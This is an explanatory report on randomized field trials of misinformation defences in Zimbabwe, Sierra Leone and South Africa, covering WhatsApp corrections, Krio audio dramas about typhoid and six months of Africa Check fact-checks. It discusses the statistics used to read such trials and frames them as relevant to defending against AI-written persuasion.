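# What African field trials on misinformation show about defending against AI persuasion

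## The channels, the terms and how to read a misinformation trial

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person who spreads it means to deceive. Since 2019, researchers have run randomized trials in several African countries to test ways of making people harder to mislead. They have sent fact-checks (published, reasoned verdicts on specific claims) over WhatsApp, taught short courses, labelled posts, and worked with radio stations and influencers. In a randomized trial, a lottery decides who gets the intervention, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the intervention.

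Those trials are now relevant to a newer problem, AI persuasion, which here means the use of AI-written messages, synthetic media or chatbot conversations to change beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. AI systems can write persuasive messages, imitate voices and hold conversations in many languages at very little cost, and experiments have measured how much this influences people. Which defences work for people who get their news from voice notes forwarded by relatives or from village radio? Up to 2024, more than four in five studies of defences against misinformation looked at the Global North. The African trials are among the few that tested defences on closed, low-data channels.

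### How a message travels on WhatsApp

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, uses end-to-end encryption, which means that only the phones in a chat hold the keys to its messages. Meta's servers relay the messages but can't read them. On a public feed such as Facebook's, Meta can recognise a post that fact-checkers have rated false and attach a warning to every copy. It can't label messages in a private WhatsApp chat this way because it can't compare their text with a list of known falsehoods.

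The company can still slow messages down, because the app counts forwards without anyone reading the content. A user can forward a message to at most five chats at a time. Once the message is five or more forwards away from its first sender, the limit drops to one chat and the app marks the message as forwarded many times. The mark doesn't show whether the message is true, and a genuine flood warning can get it as easily as a hoax. Messages can still spread fairly quickly under the five-chat limit. If every recipient forwarded a message to five new people, it would reach 3,905 people in five rounds, and a "chat" may be a group with hundreds of members. Each copy comes from someone the recipient knows, and usually nothing in it shows who wrote it.

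Organisations can use the same route through a broadcast list. A sender picks up to 256 contacts, and each receives the message as an ordinary private chat if they have saved the sender's number. A fact-checking group with 10,000 subscribers would need 40 such lists (unless it pays for WhatsApp's business service), and its audience would be people who had chosen to hear from it. That is convenient for a trial but a little misleading about what would happen to people who never sign up.

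Many African mobile operators sell bundles that cover WhatsApp or a few social apps for much less than general internet data. Conroy-Krutz, Amewunou and Amakoh (2026), in *La manière dont les Africains s'informent évolue*, a report for the survey network Afrobarometer, note that mobile data cost more in Africa than on any other continent. Someone on a WhatsApp-only bundle can read a rumour for almost nothing but must buy more data to check it on a news site. They must also buy more data to read a fact-check that puts its answer behind a link, so it matters a lot how much of the answer fits in the message itself.

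### Radio's reach, and who is online

Radio listeners need neither a data bundle nor the ability to read, and stations often broadcast in local languages. Afrobarometer interviewed 50,961 people face to face in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025, and 59% said they got news from radio at least a few times a week, against 53% for television and 50% for social media. The differences between groups matter more to a campaign planner than these averages. Radio reaches 60% of rural and 59% of urban residents, while social media reaches 34% and 65%. Among people with no formal schooling, radio reaches 53% and social media 22%. Among those over 55, the figures are 68% and 28%. Adults of 35 and under are the only age group in which social media leads, by 58% to 55%. But regular radio news listening fell by 10 percentage points over the past decade in the 28 countries that Afrobarometer surveyed throughout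 that period.

Kenyan surveys show how much the wording of a question about news sources matters. In Afrobarometer's *Kenyans strongly support media's oversight role*, which draws on interviews from April and May 2024, 79% of Kenyans got news from radio at least a few times a week, 67% from television and 57% from social media. In April 2026, the Media Council of Kenya asked 3,774 residents aged 15 and over to name their main source of news for its *State of Media 2025 Report* (2026). According to The Star's *Public trust in Kenyan media grows* (2026), 39% named social media, 31% television and 21% radio. Both results can be true, because a person may hear radio news most mornings and still consider social media their main source. Some of the gap may also come from real change over the two years between the surveys, or from the inclusion of teenagers in the later one.

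Television was the top news source in South Africa in late 2022, according to Afrobarometer's *South Africans support media's independence and watchdog role* (2024), and radio and social media each regularly supplied news to more than seven in ten citizens. Conroy-Krutz and colleagues found that 43% of Nigerians got news online, through social media or other internet sources, at least a few times a week, compared with 58% of Kenyans and 74% of South Africans. Regular social media news use in Nigeria had grown by only 10 points in a decade, from 31%. In Afrobarometer's 2022 survey, 996 of 1,600 Nigerian respondents (62%) listened to radio news at least a few times a week, according to the World Bank's *Q74a. Radio news*. Those counts are unweighted, so the national share may differ somewhat.

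In Côte d'Ivoire 59% get news online that often, but in Zimbabwe and Sierra Leone, where researchers have also tested WhatsApp campaigns, only 40% and 39% do. A trial that recruits WhatsApp users in such places samples a younger, richer and more urban group than the country as a whole. All these figures combine WhatsApp with Facebook, Twitter and other platforms, because Afrobarometer's question doesn't separate them.

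### What a defence is, and where it can act

Suppose someone gets a voice note, forwarded by a cousin, in which a supposed doctor claims that a vaccine causes infertility. Debunking means correcting a false claim after people have met it, for example by sending a message that explains why the claim is false. Prebunking means warning people about false claims or misleading techniques before they meet them. Here, that could be a message a week earlier warning that impostors posing as doctors are recording scare stories about vaccines. Researchers also call prebunking inoculation, because a weakened dose similarly prepares the body for infection. Literacy training is broader and teaches general skills for judging online content, such as asking who made a recording and where else it appears. A source cue is information about who is behind a message, such as a named organization, leader or news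 outlet. The voice note has a false source cue (the "doctor") and a misleading one (the cousin who forwarded it).

The categories overlap in practice. Someone who reads a fact-check every fortnight learns that particular stories were false and also sees how a checker works that out. Learning the method might protect them against rumours that no fact-check has covered. A six-month trial in South Africa tested that idea over WhatsApp.

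A defence can change exposure (whether people meet the false content), belief, sharing, or later attitudes and behaviour, such as whether someone gets vaccinated, trusts the government or votes. It can change exposure by, for instance, persuading people to leave a group or follow a better outlet. A defence that changes one of these four outcomes may not change the next. People share stories they doubt because the stories are funny or because warning a sister seems safer than staying silent. They may also come to disbelieve a rumour about a vaccine and still skip the appointment because the clinic is far away. It therefore helps to check which of the four outcomes a trial measured. Most measure belief, which is the easiest to ask about.

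### What the numbers mean

Take-up is the share of people who read, hear or complete what researchers offer them. If a trial offers a podcast to 1,000 people and 400 listen, comparing the 400 with the other 600 would be misleading, because the listeners were probably more interested in news to begin with and would have done better anyway. Careful researchers therefore report the intention-to-treat effect, the average difference between everyone who got the offer and everyone who did not, whatever the take-up. If the podcast improves listeners' scores by 0.15 units and does nothing for the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. Dividing 0.06 by the take-up gives the effect on listeners, 0.15, as long as the offer itself changed nothing for people who ignored it. For an official deciding whether to send the podcast to a million people, 0.06 is the relevant number because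 it includes the people who don't listen.

Trials usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies among people. This lets readers compare a trial that scores answers out of five with one that scores them out of twenty. The median person in the group without the intervention scores higher than 50% of that group. If scores follow the bell curve, a gain of 0.06 SD would put that person above 52.4% of the group, and a gain of 0.26 SD would put them above 60.3%. For effects this small, multiplying the SD figure by 40 gives the approximate gain in percentage points.

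Small effects are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly 31 participants in total divided by the square of the effect in SDs. That is about 460 people for an effect of 0.26 SD and about 8,700 for 0.06 SD, so a null result from a trial with 1,000 participants is weak evidence against an effect of 0.06 SD. Effects in SDs are also hard to compare across trials, because the SD depends on who took part and which items they rated. A gain of 0.2 SD on a quiz about one disease is not equivalent to a gain of 0.2 SD in resisting conspiracy theories.

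Attrition is the loss of participants between the start of a trial and the final survey. It distorts the results most when the two groups lose different kinds of people. Suppose each group has 500 people, half of whom can spot a given hoax, and the intervention has no effect. If 100 people in the treatment group who cannot spot the hoax find the messages annoying and block the number, 250 of the remaining 400 get it right. That is 62.5%, against 50% in the control group, an apparent gain of 12.5 points. Researchers compare how many people each group lost and what those people were like at the start, which catches the obvious cases.

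A demand effect arises when participants give the answers they think the researchers want. Someone who has received weeks of messages about fake news can guess which answer is wanted when a survey asks whether a headline is fake. Researchers reduce the problem by sending the comparison group unrelated messages of the same length, so that both groups feel studied, or by measuring what people do. Measuring behaviour is mostly impossible on WhatsApp, because the encryption that stops Meta from labelling a message also stops researchers from seeing who forwards it. They usually have to settle for sharing intention, what people say they would forward or post, which may not match what they do. Researchers can measure sharing directly on public platforms, but then they are studying a different channel. Timing also matters, because a survey on the day of the lesson cannot measure decay, the shrinking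 of an effect after the intervention ends.

### Why true items belong in the test

Nearly all these defences aim to improve discernment, the ability to tell true content from false. A common measure is the share of true items people believe minus the share of false items they believe. A trial that shows participants only false items cannot measure this. The invented figures below illustrate the problem.

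| | Believe true items | Believe false items | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Course A | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Course B | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

If a trial tests only false items, the two courses look equally good, because each cuts belief in falsehoods by 10 points. Adding true items shows that course A taught people to tell true from false, while course B taught them to doubt true and false items alike. Course B may well do harm. Given 90 true stories and 10 false ones, someone who took it would reject one more false story than before and nine more true ones, which might include a cholera warning or the correct date of an election.

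## Short correction campaigns on WhatsApp in Zimbabwe and Sierra Leone

The simplest defence to send over WhatsApp is a message that corrects one false belief. Researchers tested such campaigns in Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, in late 2019 and in Zimbabwe in April 2020. Both trials dealt with health beliefs, and in both, people who got the messages gave noticeably better answers afterwards. The Zimbabwean campaign went to about 27,000 people, but only 1 to 2% of them answered each survey. In Freetown, interviewers questioned 91% of participants a second time, but the trial had only 736 participants, and 30% of them heard none of the audio episodes.

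### Zimbabwe: the same message on Monday or on Saturday

Kubatana is a Zimbabwean civil society organisation that shares news about civil and human rights. By 2020 it had about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers, sorted into 133 broadcast lists by the month they signed up. When the government imposed a COVID-19 lockdown, Kubatana wanted to send them reliable information, and Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020) turned the campaign into an experiment, reported in *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*. Internews, an international organisation that supports independent media, helped write the messages, which Kubatana sent in English, Shona and Ndebele. The campaign ran for two weeks in April 2020, according to *Countering Covid-19 Misinformation through WhatsApp in Zimbabwe*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials.

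The first week's message explained how fast the virus spreads and why social distancing slows it. Only the second week's message was debunking in the strict sense. It addressed fake cures, such as drinking hot water or inhaling steam. Among survey respondents, 30% thought hot water would cure the virus and 25% thought steam would.

Every subscriber got both weekly messages. Each week the researchers randomly assigned the broadcast lists again, so that about half of the subscribers received the message on Monday and the rest on Saturday. Everyone got Kubatana's ordinary newsletter on Tuesday or Wednesday and a short survey on Thursday, when the Monday group had seen the message and the Saturday group had not. The newsletter also made cheating a little harder, because people had to scroll back past it to find the answers. The researchers told Leaver, in an interview for *COVID-19 Governance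 Series*, that they chose this design for ethical reasons. Some of the fake cures were potentially dangerous, and they did not want anyone to wait more than a few days for the facts.

On Thursday the Monday group scored 0.26 SD higher than the Saturday group on factual questions about that week's message. Their share of correct answers was about 7 percentage points higher, a rise of 12%, which implies that the Saturday group got roughly 58% right. A stricter analysis, which compares each broadcast list with itself across the two weeks, gives 0.45 SD. The Monday group had received the message three days earlier, so the gain shows that they remembered and accepted it, but it doesn't show that they had become better at judging rumours that Kubatana hadn't mentioned.

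### How the list experiment works

People are unlikely to admit that they have broken a lockdown, especially to an organisation that has just urged them to keep apart. Bowles and colleagues therefore used a list experiment, which lets people report a sensitive act without admitting to it. Some respondents see a short list of harmless activities and report only how many they have done. Others see the same list with one sensitive activity added, and also report only the number. If the lists are assigned at random, the two groups should do the harmless activities equally often, so any difference in the average number must come from the added item.

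In Zimbabwe, the short list had four harmless activities, and the long list added visiting a friend or relative outside the home during the lockdown. Respondents reported how many of the listed activities they had done in the past three days. The researchers randomly assigned both the length of the list and the day of the message, which gave them four kinds of WhatsApp broadcast lists. The averages in this table are invented, but the shares in the last column are the published results.

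| | Average count, four activities | Average count, visit added | Share who made a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message on Saturday, after the survey | 2.00 | 2.37 | 37% |
| Message on Monday, before the survey | 2.00 | 2.07 | 7% |

In the Saturday group, people who saw the short list reported an average of 200 activities per 100 people, and those who saw the long list reported 237. The extra 37 must be visits, so about 37% of the group broke the lockdown rule. The same subtraction gives 7% in the Monday group. The difference between the groups, 30 percentage points, is the estimated effect of the message.

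That would be an extraordinary effect for one WhatsApp message, and the estimate is much less precise than it looks. List experiments are noisy because people differ a lot in how many harmless things they do, and this one had only about 217 respondents in each of four groups. The published p-value for the 7% figure is 0.47, which implies a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of about 10 points. The true share in the Monday group could be anything from zero to about 26%. If the 37% figure is about as uncertain, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from roughly 3 to 57 points. The message probably reduced visiting, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

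Bowles and colleagues found similar effects in both weeks, which is odd because the second week's message was about fake cures, and by then both groups had already received the message about social distancing. Perhaps people who learn that there is no easy cure become more careful. The second week's effect could just as well be chance, since only 283 people answered that week, about 70 for each kind of list.

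Bowles and colleagues argue that demand effects can't explain the change in behaviour, because the list hides individual answers. That seems a bit too strong. Even without the risk of exposure, someone who has just read an appeal to keep apart may leave a visit out of the count because it is embarrassing to remember. The measure is still a self-report, though a better one than a direct question.

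### Who answered in Zimbabwe

The survey got 585 replies in the first week, about 2% of subscribers, and 283 in the second, about 1%. The Monday and Saturday groups replied at similar rates and had respondents with similar characteristics, so the comparison between them is probably fair. The result is much harder to apply to anyone else. People who answer a newsletter's survey have probably read the newsletter, and the 7-point gain was measured among such readers. If all of them had read Monday's message but only half of the other subscribers had, the average gain across all subscribers would be closer to 3.5 points.

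All 27,000 subscribers had also chosen to hear from a human rights organisation. Respondents were similar in sex and location to other Zimbabweans who often use social media (55% male against 59%, and 76% urban against 69%), but they may still have differed in whom they trusted. Every message came from Kubatana, so the trial also can't separate the effect of the correction from the effect of its sender. Later survey experiments separated the two by varying the named source.

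During the campaign, Kubatana sent three WhatsApp messages a week instead of its usual one. Four people unsubscribed, which is very few but unusual for Kubatana. Fatigue from the extra messages may also explain why survey replies halved in the second week.

For ethical reasons, the researchers treated everyone within days. That was reasonable in April 2020, but it left no untreated group after Saturday, so the trial could not measure how long subscribers' gains in knowledge lasted.

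### Sierra Leone: audio dramas about typhoid

The Freetown campaign targeted an older belief. Many Sierra Leoneans speak of "typhoid-malaria" as a single illness. Typhoid is a bacterial infection usually caught from contaminated food or water, malaria is caused by a parasite that mosquitoes carry, and doctors rarely confirm both in the same patient. But the two diseases cause similar fevers, and clinics in Sierra Leone commonly diagnose typhoid with the Widal test, which can give a positive result in someone who only has malaria. *Contagious (Mis)Communication* (Winters, 2020), the doctoral thesis behind the trial, cites a study of 200 Cameroonian patients with fever in which 48% were diagnosed with both diseases when the Widal test was used, compared with 17% when the more reliable blood culture was used. So people in Freetown may well hear the myth from a nurse, and some of them take antibiotics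 they don't need.

Winters, Oppenheim and colleagues recruited 736 adults in October 2019 for *Debunking highly prevalent health misinformation using audio dramas delivered by WhatsApp* (2021). In 21 randomly chosen sections of the city, interviewers enrolled adults who had WhatsApp and spoke Krio, the country's most widely spoken language. In the first survey, 51% believed that mosquitoes cause typhoid and 59% that typhoid always comes with malaria.

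The Freetong Players, a well-known acting group, recorded two Krio dramas, each with four episodes of two to five minutes, in which doctor and nurse characters explained the facts. In the myth-naming drama, they discussed the idea of typhoid-malaria, explained that typhoid and malaria are separate diseases, and said that mosquitoes don't cause typhoid before giving the real cause. The facts-only drama covered the same causes and precautions but never mentioned mosquitoes or the supposed link. A lottery assigned 246 people to the myth-naming drama, 245 to the facts-only drama, and 245 to a control group that got two one-minute episodes about breastfeeding.

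The researchers sent out a new episode every Monday, along with about a dollar's worth of mobile data to download it. That is a significant sum for the participants, two-thirds of whom earned $30 a month or less, and a public campaign probably couldn't afford it. Interviewers who didn't know which group each participant had been in surveyed them again in the first half of December, eight weeks after the first survey. Recruitment ended on 13 October, so the fourth episode can't have gone out before 4 November, and people answered at most five and a half weeks after it.

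Winters and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, with and without adjustment for sex, age, education, religion and income. An odds ratio below 1 means less belief in the myth. The last column compares the two dramas directly.

| | Myth named, against control | Facts only, against control | Myth named, against facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes cause typhoid, adjusted | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.46 (p = 0.002) |
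| Mosquitoes cause typhoid, unadjusted | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.61 (p = 0.039) |
| Typhoid always comes with malaria, adjusted | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.51 (p = 0.004) |
| Typhoid always comes with malaria, unadjusted | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.65 (p = 0.040) |

The 0.29 is a ratio of odds, and odds are the share who believe something divided by the share who don't. If half of the control group believes that mosquitoes cause typhoid, the odds are 0.5/0.5 = 1. Multiplying by 0.29 gives odds of 0.29, which corresponds to a share of 0.29/(1 + 0.29), or about 22%. That is about 55% fewer believers, not 71% fewer. By the same calculation, the facts-only drama, at 0.61, would leave belief at about 38%. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.29 runs from 0.18 to 0.47, which corresponds to shares of 15% to 32%.

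Karolinska Institutet, the Swedish medical university that ran the trial, reported less impressive raw percentages in its press release *Study shows how to debunk health misinformation* (2021). Belief that mosquitoes cause typhoid fell from 50% to 33% in the myth-naming group and to 36% in the facts-only group, while the control group hardly changed. The odds ratios leave out people who answered "don't know", which probably explains part of the mismatch between the 33% and the 22%. Among control participants who gave a clear yes or no in the first survey, 58% believed the myth, and an odds ratio of 0.29 would bring that down to 29%, much closer to 33%. Belief that typhoid always comes with malaria fell from about 60% to 29% in the myth-naming group and 39% in the facts-only group.

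Attrition was uneven, but it is also unlikely to explain the result. The myth-naming group lost 24 people, the facts-only group 31 and the control group 13. If the 33% refers to the 222 people who stayed in the myth-naming group, and all 24 who dropped out still believed the mosquito myth, belief in that group would be about 39%, well below the control group's level of around 50%.

### Was it better to name the myth?

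Winters and colleagues conclude that direct debunking may work best. The adjusted figures support this more clearly than the unadjusted ones. Because the researchers tested two main beliefs, they set a stricter p-value threshold of 0.025, which the unadjusted comparisons between the dramas (0.039 and 0.040) don't meet. In a large trial, random assignment would even out the groups and adjustment would hardly matter. In this one, 40% of the facts-only group had education beyond secondary school, against 33% of the myth-naming group. If better-educated people are less likely to believe the myth, the unadjusted figures make the facts-only drama look more effective than it was, and adjustment rightly corrects for that. Even so, the evidence for the myth-naming drama would be stronger if its advantage also met the threshold without adjustment.

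Delivery was also uneven. Winters reports that 183 of the 246 people in the myth-naming group (74%) received at least two episodes, compared with 134 of the 245 in the facts-only group (55%). If both dramas had reduced belief by 20 points among people who received at least two episodes and had no effect on the rest, the intention-to-treat effects would have been 15 points for the myth-naming drama and 11 for the facts-only drama. Delivery alone would then have produced a four-point gap, and the raw gap on the mosquito belief was three points.

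One way around this is to look only at people who reported hearing every episode. Among them, the myth-naming drama still did much better than the facts-only drama on the mosquito belief (adjusted odds ratio 0.15), but the difference on the link with malaria was not statistically significant. This analysis covers only about 130 people, and those who finish a drama are not a random sample of those offered it.

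The researchers also tested the dramas on 60 people who had a phone but no WhatsApp, 30 per drama. They called these people every week and played the episodes over the phone, and all but two received at least two episodes. At the end, belief was much lower in both groups than in the WhatsApp control group, with no detectable difference between the dramas on either belief. The groups are too small to settle anything, but the results do show that an audio correction can work without a smartphone, at least when someone calls every week to play it.

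The dramas also changed what people said they did. Drinking treated water protects against typhoid, and the odds of reporting it as a precaution were 2.78 times as high in the myth-naming group as in the control group, and 1.77 times as high in the facts-only group. People in the myth-naming group were also less likely to name sleeping under a bed net as protection against typhoid (odds ratio 0.43). Nets don't prevent typhoid, but this result is slightly worrying because they do prevent malaria. Sierra Leone had an estimated 3.7 million malaria cases in 2019 and about 15,000 of typhoid, so a campaign that persuaded people to give up their nets would do far more harm than good. The myth-naming drama included a reminder that nets prevent malaria, but the survey covered only precautions against typhoid, so it is unclear whether people slept under nets any less.

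### Does repeating a myth spread it?

The facts-only drama was a response to an old worry that corrections can spread false claims. A correction usually has to repeat the false claim, and people tend to find familiar claims more believable, so someone who had never heard the claim might later remember it but forget that it was false. Researchers call this a familiarity backfire effect. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020), the only clear demonstration was in an unpublished study of a flyer listing "myths" and "facts" about flu vaccines. Half an hour after reading it, people remembered a substantial share of the myths as facts.

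Before the Freetown trial began, the researchers planned to test whether naming a myth spreads it. trials.co's *Contagious Misinformation Trial (CMT)*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists this test among the secondary outcomes. The test included only people who had answered correctly in the first survey, which for the mosquito question was 287 people. They were less likely to believe the myths after the myth-naming drama than in the control group, with odds ratios of 0.35 for the mosquito belief and 0.39 for the link with malaria. The facts-only drama had no clear effect on them. The myth-naming drama therefore seems to have protected people who already knew the correct answer and might otherwise have picked up the myth from neighbours or a clinic.

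This is reassuring for familiar myths, since 94% of the participants had already heard of typhoid-malaria, but a fact-checker who sends a correction to thousands of subscribers will often reach people who have never met the rumour. Ecker and colleagues studied that case in three online experiments with 1,718 participants, using obscure claims that hardly anyone would know. Some participants saw only a correction, which repeated the claim with the word "false" and a red cross, and others saw nothing. A week later, those who had seen only corrections believed the false claims no more strongly than those who had seen nothing. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by leaving out any explanation that might have helped people remember that the claim was false.

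*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) tested corrections in short news reports about invented events. In one, a club chairman explained that a star player's absence was not due to a failed drug test, a possibility nobody had raised before. These corrections didn't backfire, either immediately or a week later. But when the researchers chose stories that would make readers doubt the correction, they found mixed evidence of a backfire. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) also failed to reproduce an earlier study in which repeating vaccine myths had backfired.

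On this evidence, a fact-checker on WhatsApp can repeat a false claim when correcting it, and explaining why it is false probably helps. The doubts that Prike and colleagues found have more bearing on who should send the correction. Many people in Zimbabwe distrusted the government, and a denial from a ministry might have made some of them suspect that the claim had some truth to it. Kubatana's subscribers and the Freetong Players' audience had less reason for such suspicion. Neither trial included a distrusted sender, so this is a guess.

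### Limits of correcting one claim at a time

A trial like the one in Freetown can show that several minutes of audio change people's minds about a specific claim for at least a few weeks. The Freetown trial measured this with only two yes-or-no questions, whether mosquitoes can give someone typhoid (no) and whether typhoid can occur without malaria (yes). Someone who had learned to reject everything would have got the second question wrong, which gives some protection against mistaking general suspicion for knowledge. But the trial didn't test discernment, because it didn't ask participants to sort unfamiliar true and false messages.

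Knowledge of one topic may not help people judge claims about others. *Mercury Project Findings* (Social Science Research Council, 2025) reports that in a later trial with 1,818 people in Freetown, lessons on how vaccines work improved judgement only on the content they covered, while training in spotting misleading techniques helped across health topics. (The training took place between May and August 2024, according to the trial's registration, *Knowledge versus Skills* (Conteh, 2024).) A campaign that corrects one claim at a time therefore needs a new message for each new rumour, and someone has to notice the rumour first.

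As Winters and colleagues acknowledge, the typhoid myth was also an easy target in one respect, because it was not politically contested. Hardly anyone in Freetown had a stake in believing that mosquitoes cause typhoid. A false story about a rigged vote count has supporters who want it to be true and may answer a correction in the same WhatsApp group within minutes. Neither trial measured how well corrections work against such opposition.

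## Six months of fact-checks on WhatsApp in South Africa

A long campaign of fact-checks on individual claims might also help people judge other claims, because they repeatedly see how a checker works. Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, a South African trial that ran from October 2020 to March 2022. After six months, people who got the fact-checks and could earn money by remembering them were slightly better at judging stories that no fact-check had covered. People who got the same fact-checks without that incentive remembered much less of them.

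Three of the five researchers had run the Zimbabwean trial. In a *Mercury Project Spotlight* interview published by EGAP, a research network on governance, they said they had first planned a chatbot for checking rumours in Zimbabwe. They asked Africa Check, a nonprofit founded in 2012 as the first fact-checking organisation in sub-Saharan Africa, to help choose which rumours to flag. Africa Check said it would also like to know whether its own work had any effect.

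### One set of fact-checks in four formats

Africa Check and the podcasting firm Volume have produced *What's Crap on WhatsApp?* since 2019. Each episode covers three rumours circulating in South Africa. For the trial, Africa Check sent participants three fact-checks over WhatsApp every two weeks for six months, or roughly 39 per person. Most dealt with politics, health or other social issues, and Africa Check had rated 72% of the claims false. For example, it rejected a story that a provincial premier's daughter had won a R200 million vaccine contract, and it found no evidence that bitter gourd leaves mixed with snails can treat a stroke.

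The researchers randomly assigned people to get fact-checks in one of four formats or to a control group that got none. The text group received a one-sentence verdict on each claim, with a link to the full article. The long podcast was Africa Check's usual episode, in which two hosts spend six to eight minutes chatting about the claims and how they checked them. The short podcast lasted four to six minutes and explained less about the checking. The empathetic podcast was the long one with added lines about why a person worried about their family might believe the story. According to the analysis plan in the online appendix to *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, these lines covered only one of the three claims in each episode.

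People in the podcast groups also got the written summaries, without the links. The trial therefore shows the effect of adding audio to a short text, but not the effect of a podcast alone.

### Recruitment and the paid quizzes

The researchers recruited people through Facebook advertisements in 21 batches between October 2020 and September 2021. Participants had to be adults in South Africa who understood English and used WhatsApp, and the advertisements targeted people who didn't follow Africa Check on Facebook. A WhatsApp chatbot ran the first survey, which 11,672 people completed. Of these, 8,947 qualified for the trial by saving Africa Check's number, answering three easy attention questions (such as what year it was) and spending more than eight minutes on the survey. They were 28 years old on average, 76% lived in urban areas and 61% were women.

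About 1,600 people left before learning which group they were in. J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa* reports that 1,898 people stayed in the control group, 781 in the text group and between 1,530 and 1,576 in each podcast group.

Every four weeks, the researchers offered all participants a six-question quiz from a separate WhatsApp account. Participants earned R10 (about $0.62) in mobile airtime for taking it and another R10 for getting at least four answers right. For a randomly chosen 83% of the people who received fact-checks, the quiz covered the past month's fact-checks. This could give them a reason to read Africa Check's messages without changing the messages. The other 17% and the whole control group got a placebo quiz about popular culture. Participants learned their score but not which answers were right, so the quiz didn't directly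 tell them what was true.

After six months, 4,543 people took the final survey. On average, they had taken 88% of the monthly quizzes and earned R155 ($9.74) over the whole study, including payments for the surveys.

### Listening and remembering

In the control group, 20% said they listened to *What's Crap on WhatsApp?*, although the trial had never sent it to them. Some may have found it themselves, and others probably overstated their listening. Among people who received the podcast and quizzes about it, the share was 36 percentage points higher. More than four in ten of them still did not report listening, even though they had stayed in the trial for six months and had a small financial reason to listen.

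The text group clicked only about 11% of the links, but missed little because the verdict was already in the WhatsApp message. Bowles and colleagues had included the links to save people the effort of searching, and concluded from the low click rate that leaving WhatsApp is itself a barrier.

People can easily exaggerate how much they listened, so the final survey also included six questions about recent fact-checks. The control group answered 2.4 correctly on average, while people who received fact-checks and quizzes about them answered about 3.0, an improvement of 0.41 SD. This shows that they remembered some of what Africa Check had sent, which is unsurprising because they had been earning airtime for doing so.

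Most participants wanted the fact-checks even once the payments stopped. In the control group, 75% asked to subscribe to the podcast, and the share was 14 points higher among people who had received fact-checks and quizzes about them. The extra demand seems to have come from months of following the fact-checks closely rather than from the survey's wording. The survey asked current recipients whether they wanted to stay subscribed, which is easier to agree to than a new subscription, but the share among recipients who got placebo quizzes was only about one point above the control group's.

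### Stories that Africa Check had not covered

The table gives the main effects in SDs, compared with the control group and adjusted for participants' initial answers and characteristics. The first five columns of figures cover people who got quizzes about the fact-checks, and the last covers people who received fact-checks in any format but got placebo quizzes. The appendix omits the minus signs from its results for separate formats, so the table restores them using the p-values.

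| | Text | Short podcast | Long podcast | Empathetic podcast | All formats | All formats, placebo quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of recent fact-checks | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Discernment on new stories | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Doubt about conspiracy theories | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Trust in social media | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
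| Sharing posts from social media | −0.09 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| COVID-19 beliefs and precautions | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Favourable views of government | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Chance alone could easily produce an estimated effect of up to about 0.07 in the "all formats" column, 0.09 in a podcast column, 0.10 in the placebo column and 0.12 in the text column, which has the fewest people.

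As a test of discernment, survey respondents rated, from 1 (not at all likely to be true) to 5 (very likely), four stories that Africa Check had not covered. The changes below are on that scale, for people who received quizzes about the fact-checks.

| Story | True or false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol makes it harder to fight a COVID-19 infection | True | −0.12 |
| COVID-19 spreads through a person's mouth or nose | True | +0.05 |
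| Almost all restaurant workers in South Africa are foreign | False | −0.18 |
| School-leaving exam marks will be inflated | False | −0.06 |

The overall gain in discernment was 0.06 SD. Bowles and colleagues say it came from more doubt about false stories, with no systematic change in confidence in true ones. That is a fair description of the average, but belief in the true story about alcohol clearly fell. This happened in all three podcast groups but not in the text group. Averaged across each pair of stories, belief fell by 0.12 points for the false ones and 0.03 for the true ones, so extra doubt about true stories cancelled about a quarter of the gain from doubting false ones. The claim about alcohol and COVID-19 resembles the fake cures that Africa Check often debunked, and some listeners may have learned to distrust all claims of that kind. This is only a guess, because the survey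 included just two true stories.

The survey also listed four conspiracy theories that Africa Check had not investigated: that someone created AIDS deliberately, that Nelson Mandela died in 1985, that COVID-19 vaccines implant microchips, and that vaccines are meant to reduce the world's population. Doubt about them rose by 0.11 SD. The effects were largest for the two vaccine theories, which are closest to the rumours in the fact-checks. For example, Africa Check had debunked a claim that a World Health Organization leader said COVID-19 vaccines kill children. But people also became slightly more doubtful that Mandela died in 1985, a claim unrelated to health, so at least some of the learning probably went beyond familiar topics. All four theories are false, so the increase in doubt could reflect better judgement or general suspicion.

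There is some evidence that people learned how to check stories. They scored 0.10 SD higher on a 13-item index of good and bad ways to do so. For example, the share who knew they could search for the source of an image rose from 11% to 18%. They also reported paying slightly more attention to whether posts were true (0.06 SD).

### What changed outside the quiz questions

Trust in Facebook, Twitter and similar platforms fell by 0.08 SD. The researchers left WhatsApp out of this measure because it had delivered the fact-checks. Trust in radio and television news did not fall significantly, which is reassuring because fact-checks that made people distrust everything would have lowered it too.

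The trial found no effect on how many people used social media for news, or on getting news from radio, television, friends or family. If rumours keep reaching people at the same rate, this kind of defence has to work every time someone reads one.

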